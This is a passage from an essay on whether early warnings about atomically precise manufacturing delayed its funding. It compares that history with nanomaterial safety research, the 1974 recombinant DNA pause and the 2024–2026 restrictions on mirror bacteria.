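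Governments did not adopt either proposal, but some leading scientists tried to distance their field from the dangers. Richard Smalley, the chemist who argued that Drexler's assemblers were impossible, was also one of the NNI's most prominent supporters. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) reports that Smalley objected both on scientific grounds and because he believed that speculation about the dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology. Smalley ended his exchange with Drexler by accusing him and his allies of having "scared our children". According to The Kurzweil Library's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly*, Drexler replied that Smalley had spent years trying to calm the public with false denials of what advanced nanotechnology could do.

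The clearest loss for APM came in Congress. One version of the 2003 nanotechnology bill would have ordered a study of whether molecular manufacturing was technically feasible and, if so, a timeline and research agenda. As passed, the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) instead ordered a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules join up without a machine to position them. The New Atlantis, an American journal on technology and society, pointed out that scientists had already achieved this, so the study could not answer the question that supporters of the original study had asked.

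An official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, which represented companies working on mainstream nanotechnology, told a reporter that the group had asked Senator John McCain's staff to remove the original study. The Alliance's president later mocked people who suspected this and called the ideas of Drexler and his supporters "comic relief".

The change mattered less than it first seemed. The National Research Council still looked briefly at Drexler's proposals in its 2006 review and recommended experiments. But no large federal programme followed, and most federal nanotechnology money kept going to other work.

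### The claim that APM was starved of money

Drexler's *Radical Abundance* (2013) and J. Storrs Hall's *Where Is My Flying Car?* (2018) both argue, with different emphases, that other researchers took over the name and the money that belonged to APM. Hall is a computer scientist who has also worked on nanotechnology.

Drexler had already set out his version in *Nanotechnology: From Feynman to Funding* (2004). He wrote that the broad definition let specialists in many fields use the excitement about building with atoms to promote work that had little to do with it. He thought they then obscured the original idea because they misunderstood its technical basis, distrusted its promise and feared that its dangers would worry the public. So even in his account, fear was only one of several causes.

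Hall puts more weight on competition. He calls his explanation the Machiavelli Effect, after Machiavelli's observation that anyone who introduces a new order makes enemies of everyone who did well under the old one. Once the government offered money for nanotechnology, people who made powders and nanotubes hurried to relabel their work as nanotechnology. They then had every reason to keep a rival vision from getting funded.

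If APM lost its funding because people feared grey goo, Drexler and Joy might have helped it by keeping quiet. If it lost the funding because of competition, that would probably have happened even if nobody had ever mentioned grey goo.

### How strong the evidence for fear is

Some of the evidence does point to fear. At the time, Baum described Smalley's concern about public support, and the bill lost its feasibility study within a year of *Prey* and *The Big Down*. The Foresight Institute says that Joy's article threatened government funding, and that this led Smalley to deny that molecular manufacturing was possible.

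But Smalley could have worried about funding and also sincerely believed that the machines wouldn't work. The Alliance's motives are unclear as well. Its president ridiculed Drexler's ideas instead of calling them dangerous, and a business group might use ridicule that way to get investors to take its members seriously.

The warnings don't seem to have frightened Congress much. Kurzweil, who had written about the dangers, testified at the House Science Committee's April 2003 hearing on *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*. Congress later authorised about $3.7 billion over four years for five agencies. The final law kept a requirement for experts to study the dangers of "self-replicating nanoscale machines or devices", including what would happen if someone released them into nature, but not whether anyone could build the factories that might make them.

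The book's promises also attracted people and money. Smalley wrote in his exchange with Drexler that reading *Engines of Creation* had started his interest in nanotechnology. The New Atlantis argued that politicians who voted for the NNI had Drexler's revolution in mind rather than products like stain-resistant trousers. One congressman told the House that the country was moving "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication". If the book helped to create the NNI, its net effect on APM's funding could still have been positive, even if most of the money went to other fields.

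The grey goo warning probably did the most damage by making Drexler look unserious. *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*, from his former organisation, the Foresight Institute, calls the picture of indestructible artificial microbes "a major impediment" to scientists taking his proposal seriously. Drexler and others had meanwhile concluded that tiny free-roaming replicators were an inefficient way to manufacture anything. *You have been 'grey gooed'*, in Times Higher Education, reported that by 2004 he was calling grey goo "an obsolete distraction". He still thought that advanced nanotechnology raised serious concerns. But the original warning was about free-roaming replicators, so it became a liability when he replaced them with a factory in his proposal.

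### Other reasons for slow progress

Doubts about feasibility are older than the public scare, which began in 2000. Physicists were telling Joy around 1990, a decade before his article, that nanotechnology might not work. Progress was also slow before 2000, which the scare can't explain. IBM researchers moved single atoms in 1989, but nobody had turned this into a method of manufacturing by 2000.

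Federal agencies had been funding nanoscale research for more than a decade before the NNI began, so chemists and materials scientists were not newcomers to the field. The idea that materials scientists hijacked the initiative is therefore also too simple. A reader of The New Atlantis who commented on a later article similarly called the hijacking story a "futurists' fable" and thought the real history was more complex.

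Technical difficulty is a strong explanation for the slow progress. Snodin expects APM to be an enormous engineering challenge. A possible early step in Drexler's plan is to use protein structures to hold molecules in position while they react. In 2022, Snodin noted in *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area* that nobody had demonstrated this, despite great progress in protein engineering. That field was well funded and was not associated with grey goo. But few protein engineers were trying to do it, so the failure may reflect a lack of interest as much as difficulty.

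The absence of early products would explain that lack of interest. A chemist who designs a better protein may end up with a drug, but one who builds a slow, clumsy molecular arm has nothing to sell. Companies would have avoided such work even if Drexler had never warned of dangers and had written only about benefits such as solar panels.

Snodin's very rough guess is that people have come about 10% of the way to APM in 35 years. At a steady pace, the rest would take another 315 years. Even if the warnings halved the rate of progress for the whole period, people would have come only 20% of the way without them. The warnings could explain a long delay only if the lost funding would have led to a breakthrough that sped up all later work. That is possible, but there isn't much evidence for it.

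McCluskey estimates that Drexler's kind of nanotechnology would cost about a billion dollars to build, less than 5% of what Congress had given the NNI by 2015. If he is right, officials could easily have afforded to try. But most of the experts Open Philanthropy interviewed were less optimistic, and a careful official who believed them could have refused for reasons unrelated to fear.

IEEE Spectrum's *Is a lack of government funding holding back molecular nanotechnology* accepts that political manoeuvring may well have happened, but doubts that a lack of money explains the lack of experiments. This seems right to me as far as the main cause goes—

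fear probably cost APM a formal study and some grants, but it is unlikely to account for most of the past forty years.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Each explanation implies something that historians or funders could check.

| Main cause | What we should find if it is true | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of the dangers | Support for APM fell after 2000, and reviewers rejected proposals because of the dangers | Congress dropped the feasibility study in 2003, but progress was already slow before 2000 |
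| Competition for funds | Established fields also pushed out new rivals that frightened nobody | Many fields adopted the nanotechnology label once money was available |
| Technical difficulty | Well-funded teams that aim directly at APM also progress slowly | Very few such teams have existed |
| No early products | Companies stay away even where APM has a good reputation | Few companies have tried |
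| Doubts about feasibility | Scientists gave technical objections before the scare, and still give them in private | Physicists raised doubts around 1990 |

The most direct evidence would be the funding agencies' files. Reviewers' comments on rejected proposals would show whether they cited public alarm, flawed chemistry or better uses for the funds. If researchers rarely applied, historians would have to ask them why, because some may have hidden an interest in APM to protect their careers, which grant files would not show.

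By 2015 almost every country that supported research had a national nanotechnology programme, and none had built a nanofactory. This is weak evidence against any explanation that depends on American politics. It is weak because scientists everywhere read the same journals and may have picked up the same low opinion of Drexler.

Funding a serious attempt would show better than any archive whether lack of money or technical difficulty held the work back. The one small test so far began in 2008, when a British government agency gave Philip Moriarty, a Nottingham physicist, more than £1.5 million to investigate whether a microscope tip could build diamond structures atom by atom, as Freitas and Merkle had proposed. His group learned to flip single silicon atoms with a tip, but it has not reported building diamond this way. That suggests the work is hard, but it is weak evidence about what a programme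 a hundred times larger could do.

The American government later showed some interest too. In August 2015 the Department of Energy held a workshop on integrated nanosystems for atomically precise manufacturing. A 2017 post on the personal blog The Question Concerning Technology, based on the workshop's materials, called it an overstatement to say that the department was funding Drexler's vision. Still, officials were by then willing to use the term "atomically precise manufacturing" openly, so its bad reputation had not been permanent.

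### Safety research on nanomaterials

Warnings about nanomaterials had a much clearer effect. The ETC Group's *Nanotech* (2004) reported that by July 2004, governments on both sides of the Atlantic were reluctantly admitting that their safety rules might not be adequate for nanoscale materials. The group had a reason to say so because it wanted a moratorium, but researchers who did not want one also thought that safety work had fallen behind.

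According to a commentary on Project Syndicate, the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies at the Woodrow Wilson Center estimated that about 1% of the $1.1 billion US federal nanotechnology budget for 2005, or $11 million, went to research highly relevant to health and environmental safety. That research had no apparent strategy. Estimates of what the United States needed to spend on such research ranged from $50 million to $100 million a year. Meanwhile, companies were selling more than 500 products that they described as using nanotechnology, including cosmetics, car parts and tableware.

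By 2010, safety research had risen to roughly 5% of the NNI's spending, or about $90 million, according to the government's own budget reports. Part of the increase comes from a looser definition, since officials counted more kinds of work than the highly relevant projects included in the 1% figure. But spending clearly grew, and it reached the range critics had asked for.

Some of the most important early evidence came from a small British experiment. In 2008 Craig Poland, Ken Donaldson and colleagues reported in *Nature Nanotechnology* that long carbon nanotubes could act like asbestos. Some nanotubes have a long, thin shape similar to that of asbestos fibres, which is part of what makes the fibres dangerous. Immune cells that try to swallow asbestos fibres can't fully enclose them, which causes lasting inflammation.

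The researchers injected 50 micrograms of material into the abdominal cavities of mice. The lining there resembles the lining around the lungs, where asbestos causes a cancer called mesothelioma. Some mice received long, straight nanotubes and others short or tangled ones. For comparison, the researchers gave other mice long asbestos fibres, short asbestos fibres or ordinary carbon particles. They looked for inflammation after one day and for scar-like lumps after seven.

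Long nanotubes caused both, much as long asbestos fibres did. Short and tangled nanotubes had little effect. So the danger seemed to come from the fibres' length and stiffness, not simply from their being small or made of carbon.

This pilot study used small groups of mice and lasted only a week, too short for cancer to develop. The injections also bypassed the lungs, so the study couldn't show whether workers would breathe in enough long fibres to harm them. But it gave other researchers specific questions to answer in place of a vague worry about nanotechnology. They could measure the length of the fibres in a product, count how many got into a factory's air and test what happened to animals that inhaled them.

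The NNI published safety research plans in 2006 and 2008, and a much fuller strategy in 2011, when the initiative was more than ten years old. The 2011 strategy covered six areas, including measurement, human exposure and environmental effects, and divided them into 26 research needs and 120 smaller ones. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Environmental, Health, and Safety Research Strategy* (2024) reviewed progress since then and updated the plan.

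Much of that progress was in measurement. Laboratories can now detect single metal particles at concentrations of a few parts per billion or less. They can also find carbon nanotubes in soil and living tissue by heating samples with microwaves, but they need custom-built equipment and must already know the type of nanotube. Better models estimate how much of a material reaches the cells in a laboratory dish, which matters because particles settle at different speeds.

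The main gap is that researchers have mostly tested clean, freshly made particles in the laboratory, while in ordinary life people are exposed to particles that have weathered, dissolved or stuck to other things, usually in small amounts over many years. The council's description of the NNI as proactive on safety is fair for the period after 2006, but less so for the years when safety research received 1% of the budget.

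### European rules

The European Union went further than the United States in writing special rules for nanomaterials. Under a 2009 law that mostly took effect in 2013, cosmetics companies must mark nanomaterials in their ingredient lists and notify the European Commission about many of them six months before sale. Since 2020, companies that register a chemical have had to describe its nanoscale forms separately, including their size, shape and surface.

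In 2014 a European Parliament committee backed a draft report that proposed a moratorium on nanomaterials in food. The law that followed in 2015 instead requires companies to get approval before they sell food containing engineered nanomaterials.

The EU did ban one widely used food ingredient that contains some nanoparticles, the white pigment titanium dioxide, which manufacturers put in sweets, sauces and chewing gum. In 2021 the EU's food safety agency said it could no longer consider the pigment safe because it couldn't rule out damage to DNA, and the ban took effect in 2022. British scientific advisers were not convinced by the agency's reasoning, and Britain kept the pigment legal. Nobody had shown that the pigment harmed consumers, so the ban was precautionary, but the EU probably gave up little because the pigment only makes food look whiter.

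### Growth and avoided harm

Safety work does not seem to have held nanomaterials back much. One estimate put worldwide sales of products that use nanotechnology at $731 billion in 2012. That figure covers whole products, not just the nanomaterials in them, so it exaggerates the size of the industry. It is also well below what people had expected. The Project Syndicate commentary gave a forecast of $2.6 trillion for 2014, more than three times the 2012 estimate. But early forecasts for new technologies are often too high, and a financial crisis came in between, so the shortfall can't be attributed to safety rules.

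American public funding for nanotechnology rose from the start of the NNI until 2010, including the years when alarm was greatest. *Nanotechnology: A Policy Primer* (2016), also by the Congressional Research Service, reports that it then fell by 25% by 2016, while federal research spending as a whole fell by less than 1%. The scare peaked around 2003, so it is unlikely to explain cuts that began seven years later. The same report says that EU countries had overtaken the United States in nanotechnology papers published, so Europe's stricter rules on products had not stopped research there.

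The harm that the research prevented is harder to estimate. After the early studies, the US workplace safety research agency recommended in 2013 that workers breathe no more than one microgram of carbon nanotubes or nanofibres per cubic metre of air, averaged over a shift. The World Health Organization's cancer agency later classed one type of long, stiff nanotube as possibly causing cancer in humans, and found too little evidence to classify the others. Employers who follow this advice enclose their machines, filter the air and give workers masks.

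No one has reported a large outbreak of disease among nanotube workers. But asbestos usually takes decades to cause mesothelioma, and companies have made nanotubes in large amounts only since the 2000s, so it is too early to rule one out. Even if no outbreak comes, it will be difficult to tell whether the precautions worked or the danger was small. The case for the research is that it was cheap and gave employers a specific reason to control a specific kind of fibre. With asbestos, most employers acted only after many workers had died.

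### Why warnings were more useful for nanomaterials

Nanomaterials researchers had samples to test, so they could narrow a warning that turned out to be too broad. They could put a nanotube under a microscope, give it to a mouse and compare it with a fibre that doctors already understood. The ETC Group had wanted a moratorium on all synthetic nanoparticles, but the mouse study pointed to long, stiff fibres. A worldwide moratorium in 2003 would have stopped a great many products that did not pose that danger.

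The first warnings about APM gave researchers much less to work on. Some useful thinking was possible, since Freitas could calculate how much heat grey goo would release and Drexler could replace free-roaming assemblers with a factory. But nobody could run an experiment to test whether a nanofactory was dangerous. People who feared grey goo and people who laughed at it could both keep their views, and the argument became one about reputations.

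The word "nanotechnology" made this worse, because the money Congress provided for its safety went almost entirely to existing materials. All six research areas in the 2011 strategy concern engineered nanomaterials, and none is about factories that could make weapons or copy themselves. This was sensible for officials who had to protect workers and consumers. As a result, though, two decades of federal safety research have left people only slightly better prepared for APM, mainly through better instruments for measuring very small things.

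## Recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria as tests of early restraint

The warnings about APM never led to a formal limit on research, so they can't show what would be lost under one. Biologists have tried several times to limit their own work before it harmed anyone, and two of those attempts are useful to compare with APM. In 1974 they paused some experiments with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining pieces of DNA from different sources. Since 2024 many have also argued that nobody should ever build mirror bacteria, hypothetical cells made from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life.

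### The letter and the pause

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters. Other scientists worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer found a fairly simple way to copy foreign DNA in bacteria, so many more laboratories could soon do this kind of work.

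Berg discussed the problem with a small group of scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974, and *Science* published their letter that July. The eleven signatories, including Berg and Baltimore, asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The signatories admitted that the danger they feared was unproven. For experiments with other animal DNA, they asked only for care.

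Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as "universally observed" and as the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. Time's contemporary account, *Doomsday*, found only one precedent for such self-policing, in 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany. The request to biologists was easier to follow because few laboratories could yet do the experiments, and the letter included a plan to end the pause by holding an international meeting.

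### Asilomar and the 1976 guidelines

The meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. It drew 134 scientists according to *Time*, or 150 according to the National Library of Medicine, along with lawyers and other guests. Almost all of them accepted that containment should be an essential part of planning each experiment. Most work could then resume, with stricter containment for experiments that seemed more dangerous. The organisers set out the details in the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), which the National Academy of Sciences approved in May.

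In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned these principles into guidelines that combined a physical and a biological scale of containment. The physical scale ran from P1, an ordinary tidy laboratory, to P4, a sealed building with airlocks where workers showered before leaving. The biological scale ran from EK1 to EK3 and rated how unlikely the bacteria were to survive outside the laboratory. EK2 required that no more than one cell in 100 million could maintain the foreign DNA outside the laboratory. EK3 required tests in animals to confirm the same limit.

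A researcher could make up for a less secure building with safer bacteria. For example, copying unsorted DNA from humans or monkeys required either a P3 laboratory with EK3 bacteria or a P4 laboratory with EK2 bacteria. The guidelines banned a few experiments, including any that released the new organisms into the environment. They applied only to NIH-funded research, though other federal agencies soon adopted them and most companies said they would follow them.

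NIH loosened the rules as evidence came in. Most experiments used K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that laboratories had kept since 1922. British researchers reported in 1975 that when volunteers swallowed K-12, it usually disappeared from their guts within days. In 1977, infectious disease specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that researchers were unlikely to turn K-12 into an epidemic germ by accident.

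NIH scientists then tested the fear directly by putting DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, into K-12 and giving the bacteria to mice. Mice that swallowed the bacteria did not catch the virus, and the bacteria or their DNA, when injected, were far less likely to infect mice than the virus itself. Revised guidelines took effect in January 1979, and by the early 1980s NIH had exempted most routine work with K-12.

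### What had to wait

The pause itself lasted seven months, but some experiments waited years for the guidelines, for weakened bacteria or for the later loosening.

| Event | Time after the letter |
|---|---|
| Asilomar meeting, February 1975 | 7 months |
| NIH guidelines, June 1976 | 23 months |
| Bacteria make human insulin, September 1978 | About 4 years |
| Genentech sells shares to the public, October 1980 | About 6 years |
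| US regulators approve the insulin, October 1982 | About 8 years |

Three American teams raced to make insulin in bacteria, and the rules affected each of them differently. A team at the University of California, San Francisco, copied the rat insulin gene in 1977, but had to destroy its first batch and start again because it had used a carrier that NIH had not yet certified. At Harvard, Walter Gilbert's team lost time when the city of Cambridge halted the riskier experiments from July 1976 to February 1977. In 1978 the team flew to a high-containment laboratory in England to copy the human gene, but rat DNA had contaminated its sample. Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded in 1976, won the race. It worked with chemists who built the human gene from scratch, so the strict rules for DNA taken from human cells didn't apply.

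So the rules affected who won more than whether anyone would succeed. Even if caution caused the whole 23-month delay between the letter and the guidelines, and set back every later step by as much, doctors would otherwise have had the new insulin in late 1980 instead of late 1982. Most diabetics could use insulin from pigs and cows in the meantime, so the delay probably did little harm to their health.

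The harm from delaying a recombinant drug depends on whether patients have a safe substitute. Children who needed growth hormone used to receive it from the pituitary glands of dead people. In 1985 doctors discovered that some patients had caught Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, from contaminated batches. Later that year, US regulators approved a version made in bacteria. If the rules had delayed that version by two years, more children would have received hormone that could carry the disease.

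Research on tumour viruses was delayed longest, and its losses are harder to estimate because nobody knows which discoveries would have come sooner. But industry recovered quickly. Genentech's shares more than doubled on their first day of trading, before the company had sold any insulin.

### Cheap insurance or a false alarm

Admirers of Asilomar think scientists gained trust and knowledge while giving up very little. The pause was short, it covered a small part of biology, and the strictness of the rules changed with the evidence. Congress considered several bills to regulate the research but passed none.

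The claim about trust is only partly convincing. Cambridge halted experiments sixteen months after Asilomar, and the scientists' own alarm had helped make the city's politicians nervous. The meeting's organisers also left out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people, which were among the public's greatest worries. The encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference* describes the meeting's broader implications as controversial.

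Critics say the scientists were guarding against a danger that never existed. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, had signed the letter but soon regretted it and campaigned against the rules. Scientists have since done a great many experiments with recombinant DNA, mostly under light rules, and none is known to have caused an epidemic.

This is good evidence that the danger was small, but most of it comes from the years after NIH loosened the rules. Suppose someone in 1974 saw a 5% chance that the paused experiments could cause a disaster, and expected strict containment to prevent nine in ten such disasters. She would have put the chance of no disaster under containment at 95% + 4.5% = 99.5%. After years of strict containment without a disaster, her 5% estimate should have fallen only to about 4.5%. The tests on volunteers and mice were far more informative, because they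 could have shown that the fear was justified.

Even if we now knew for certain that the experiments were harmless, the pause would not have been a mistake, because nobody knew that in 1974. If a disaster would have done 1,000 times as much harm as the pause, and the precautions would have prevented nine in ten disasters, the pause was worthwhile at any probability of disaster above about 0.11%. When the probability is that low, most worthwhile precautions will turn out not to have been needed.

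A fairer criticism uses only what people could have learned at the time. The signatories were mostly molecular biologists, and bacteriologists already suspected that K-12 was too feeble to spread. Feeding it to volunteers was a quick, simple experiment. If the group had consulted specialists in infectious disease in 1973, NIH might have started with milder rules. So stopping was reasonable, but scientists could have found out sooner that they didn't need to be so strict.

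### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many of life's molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make mirror-image proteins and pieces of DNA, and some biologists hoped to build a whole mirror cell. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found two US government grants for this purpose, both from 2019 and together worth nearly $4 million.

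*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe et al.), published in *Science* in December 2024, argued that nobody should build mirror bacteria. Its 38 authors included immunologists, ecologists, biosecurity experts and two Nobel laureates. Some had wanted to build mirror bacteria themselves, and most had at first doubted that the danger was serious. They published a 299-page technical report with the paper.

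Their main concern was that immune systems might fail to notice or stop a mirror bacterium, because they recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. Viruses and many predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not control it either. The researchers could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. They presented this as a plausible scenario rather than a forecast.

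Weakened bacteria had been an important part of the solution at Asilomar, but the *Science* paper rejected that approach for mirror bacteria. Safeguards might fail through evolution or human error, and once a safe version existed, someone could remove its safeguards fairly easily or build another without them. The paper therefore recommended that nobody create mirror organisms, even with built-in containment, unless compelling evidence showed that the danger was not extraordinary.

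They also wanted to stop work a few steps earlier, before anyone made a complete mirror genome or all the mirror proteins a cell needs. But they proposed no new limits on making mirror molecules for medicine, and thought much research on synthetic cells should continue.

The authors estimated that creating mirror life was at least a decade away. *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives a range of 10 to 50 years and quotes Jack Szostak, one of the 38 authors, saying that it is "probably quite some ways off".

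Experts had known about the idea of mirror life for a long time without seeing the danger. George Church, a Harvard geneticist, told Wired in 2010 that mirror germs could not infect people, according to *Biological risk from the mirror world*. He and Ed Regis also wrote enthusiastically about mirror life in their book *Regenesis*, and *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* says they saw it as a contained system that would not affect other organisms. Church later signed the *Science* paper. People had thought mirror cells were safe because they would hardly interact with ordinary life. This is now the main reason to fear them, because an immune system can't fight a microbe it can't interact with. A list of mirror life's dangers written in 2010 would probably have left this one out.

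### From a warning to a funding ban

The British government's chief scientific adviser held a discussion with experts in January 2025. Nearly a hundred scientists, ethicists and policymakers met in Paris that June, as The Debrief reported, and conferences followed in Manchester and Singapore. Japanese researchers held a symposium in September, and the US National Academies held a workshop.

These meetings were not fully independent of one another. *Mirror life at the crossroads*, a report on the Japanese discussions, says that some of the *Science* paper's authors had set up the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund to continue the debate. The fund asked for the American workshop, whose proceedings appeared as the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). Two of the paper's authors also took part in the British discussion. Organisers who know the subject are useful, but agreement at these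 meetings is weaker evidence than agreement among reviewers who started separately.

International bodies took up the warning in 2026. In February, WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* found few foreseeable benefits from mirror life. In March, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called for a global forum to agree on "red lines" well before anyone could build a mirror organism. UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and called for a worldwide moratorium.

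In July 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* banned federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms. The ban came 19 months after the *Science* paper, slightly less than the 23 months between Berg's letter and the NIH guidelines.

The policy leaves gaps. Purely computational work remains legal in most cases. Universities that take federal money must report dangerous research funded by others, but the government only encourages institutions without federal money to follow similar rules. The policy acknowledges that stopping all such research by Americans would take a new law.

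No binding worldwide ban exists either, as The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* pointed out in October 2026. The column, written by people who had helped host a meeting on the subject in Singapore the week before, also reported that researchers in Minnesota had assembled a synthetic cell that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. The cell is made of ordinary rather than mirror-image molecules, and the column doesn't count it as alive, but it suggests that one of the main obstacles to making a mirror cell is getting smaller.

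### The critics' case

Much of the alarm rests on extrapolation. The experts in the British discussion, reported in the Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025), noted that the mismatch in shape might hide a mirror bacterium from the immune system, but might also prevent it from doing some of the things that make ordinary bacteria harmful. They did not know which effect would be stronger. They thought some existing antibiotics could treat an infection, though nobody could treat a whole ecosystem. They also put mirror cells "at least decades away", and wanted preparations to be proportionate to that timescale.

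Critics also worry about losing useful research. More than 20 approved medicines contain at least one right-handed amino acid, according to the Straits Times column, and one drug for dialysis patients consists almost entirely of them. The body breaks down mirror molecules slowly, so they can last longer as drugs. The British experts warned that banning all research on mirror life could stop such advances and would leave Britain less able to manage the risks.

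This is a strong argument against a broad ban, but the *Science* paper never asked for one. The disagreement is about which steps toward a living mirror cell should be off limits. Stopping at an earlier step is safer but rules out more useful work. WHO notes that some scientists would forbid mirror ribosomes, the machines that would make mirror proteins. The British experts suggested limiting the length of mirror DNA, which would leave short strands available for medicine. But that limit could hinder efforts to use long strands of mirror DNA to store computer data, a use that appeals because the molecule is so durable.

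Critics and supporters also disagree about whether mirror bacteria would be useful. Biologists had hoped to use them to produce mirror molecules, and *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* objects that much of the discussion has focused on the dangers. WHO expects improved chemical methods to supply enough of these molecules instead. The British experts noted that chemists still cannot make some promising ones in large amounts, so a ban on mirror bacteria may keep those scarce if the chemistry doesn't improve. That is a small loss if mirror bacteria carry even a remote chance of global catastrophe.

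Better evidence would help, but the most informative experiment would be to create a mirror organism, which is what people want to prevent. The British experts said that many of the risks would remain poorly understood unless mirror life were created. Researchers can safely study how immune systems react to separate mirror molecules, as the *Science* paper recommends. Such tests could weaken or strengthen the case for a ban, but they can't show how a whole organism would spread.

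*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, published by the research organisation RAND in July 2026, argues that governments cannot wait for early warning signs and then adapt. Containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. If so, an adaptive limit that a regulator tightens as harms appear would be the wrong tool. The argument is sound if the danger is as great as the *Science* paper warns it could be. If the danger is much smaller, prevention still blocks little research, because few people are trying to build such cells.

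### Comparing the two cases with APM

Five features help to explain why restraint was feasible in these two cases, and how far APM resembles them.

| Feature | Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Mirror bacteria | APM |
|---|---|---|---|
| A definable forbidden step | Yes, two kinds of experiment | Yes for a living cell, but people dispute the earlier steps | Only for finished machines |
| A small expert community | Yes | Yes | Few people aim at APM, but many may contribute without knowing it |
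| A testable hazard | Yes, with weakened bacteria and mice | Partly, using separate molecules | Mostly by calculation |
| Benefits available by another route | Yes for insulin, less so for other products | Mostly | For some benefits, such as solar power |
| Commercial pressure | Little in 1974, strong by 1980 | Little | Little so far |

Berg's group could ask for a pause in one page because the signatories knew exactly which experiments they meant, and any biologist could tell whether she was about to do one. APM has no equivalent set of experiments to pause. A ban on machines that copy themselves outdoors would miss factories that make weapons, and most of the research leading up to APM has other uses.

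A small research community can police itself. At Asilomar, many of the people who could do the experiments fitted into one conference centre. An equivalent meeting on APM would miss most of the chemists and biologists whose work might contribute to the technology. Several scientists who signed the *Science* paper had hoped to build mirror cells, and their recommendation is more credible because it meant giving up their own plans.

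Testing can also allow restraint to end. NIH could relax its rules because researchers had checked whether the bacteria survived and whether the virus spread. No test of mirror bacteria is both safe and complete, so a ban could last indefinitely, which is acceptable only because people would lose so little. People would lose much more from an indefinite ban on APM if the technology could do even part of what its supporters hope.

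The benefits lost to a limit also depend on how much work it covers and whether people can get the same benefits elsewhere. Suppose a field produces benefits worth 100 a year. A two-year halt to the whole field loses 200. A two-year ban on 2% of the work loses 4, or 2 if people can get half of those benefits another way. The figures are invented, but they show why a ban on mirror bacteria can lose little while a ban on all mirror molecules would lose a lot.

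Restraint is easier to secure before companies depend on a technology. Berg's group wrote its letter two years before Genentech existed, so the pause didn't threaten any company's main product or any investor's savings. A similar request in 1981 would have met far more resistance. APM is still at the earlier stage, since its first steps have few commercial uses. But early restraint is hard to put into practice because nobody can yet say which steps a rule should forbid.

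"Confronting risks of mirror life" could name a complete mirror genome as a step to avoid because biologists know that every bacterium needs a genome. Nobody has a similar list of parts that every route to a dangerous nanofactory would need. Engineers could start one without stopping anyone's research. They might find that no such part exists, in which case a narrow ban on the steps towards APM would not work.

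## Early measures short of stopping research

Governments and researchers can prepare for APM without knowing which components every route to a nanofactory would need. They can favour technologies that are easy to abandon, design machines that are hard to misuse, pay for defences, and agree in advance how to respond to signs of progress. These measures let most research continue, but each protects against only some of the dangers.

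### Keeping mistakes cheap to correct

Collingridge assumed that people would make mistakes with any new technology. He advised them to choose technologies whose mistakes they could find quickly and correct cheaply, rather than try to solve his dilemma with better forecasts. Genus and Stirling explain that he judged a technology tolerant of error if people could soon discover and fix a wrong decision, and if that decision left them only slightly worse off than the right one. When nobody could estimate the cost of a remedy, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because people lose less by abandoning them.

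He also wanted variety, so that a society never depends on one technology. Many small units are easier to change than a few large ones, but their owners give up economies of scale, which is the main drawback for progress. His signs of an inflexible technology were long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle.

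Collingridge's signs indicate how hard it is for an owner to change course, but not how hard it is to make every owner do so. A desktop nanofactory looks ideal by these signs, because it would be small, cheap and quick to build, and its owner could scrap it with little loss. But scrapping one factory would do nothing about the others, or about a design file that anyone could copy.

His advice is more useful before a factory exists. Without waiting for a warning, funders can support several routes to precise manufacturing, so that nobody has to defend a dangerous route because it is the only one left.

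Genus and Stirling argue that people who cite Collingridge often reduce his remedy to watching for errors and keeping technologies correctable. Collingridge also worried about who makes the decisions. Competing firms or states may all try to perfect one version of a technology and stop looking for alternatives. Experts may be too optimistic, or too close to the organisations that pay them. He therefore wanted groups with different interests to share power over a technology, each with a veto.

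He never explained how to decide which groups are affected, or how the weaker ones could prevail. APM might affect everyone, and if every group had a veto, one of them would probably use it. A measure meant to keep the technology flexible could then work like a ban.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

*Social Control of Technological Risks* suggests a way round each half of the dilemma. To improve knowledge, governments could carry out more speculative risk assessments. Assessors would ask how people might want to use a new capability, without waiting for proof of harm, and would state their uncertainty, in numbers if possible. They would also try to set bounds on what could happen, much as Freitas did for grey goo. Such work costs little and could start now, but it goes wrong if the assessors consider only the worst cases.

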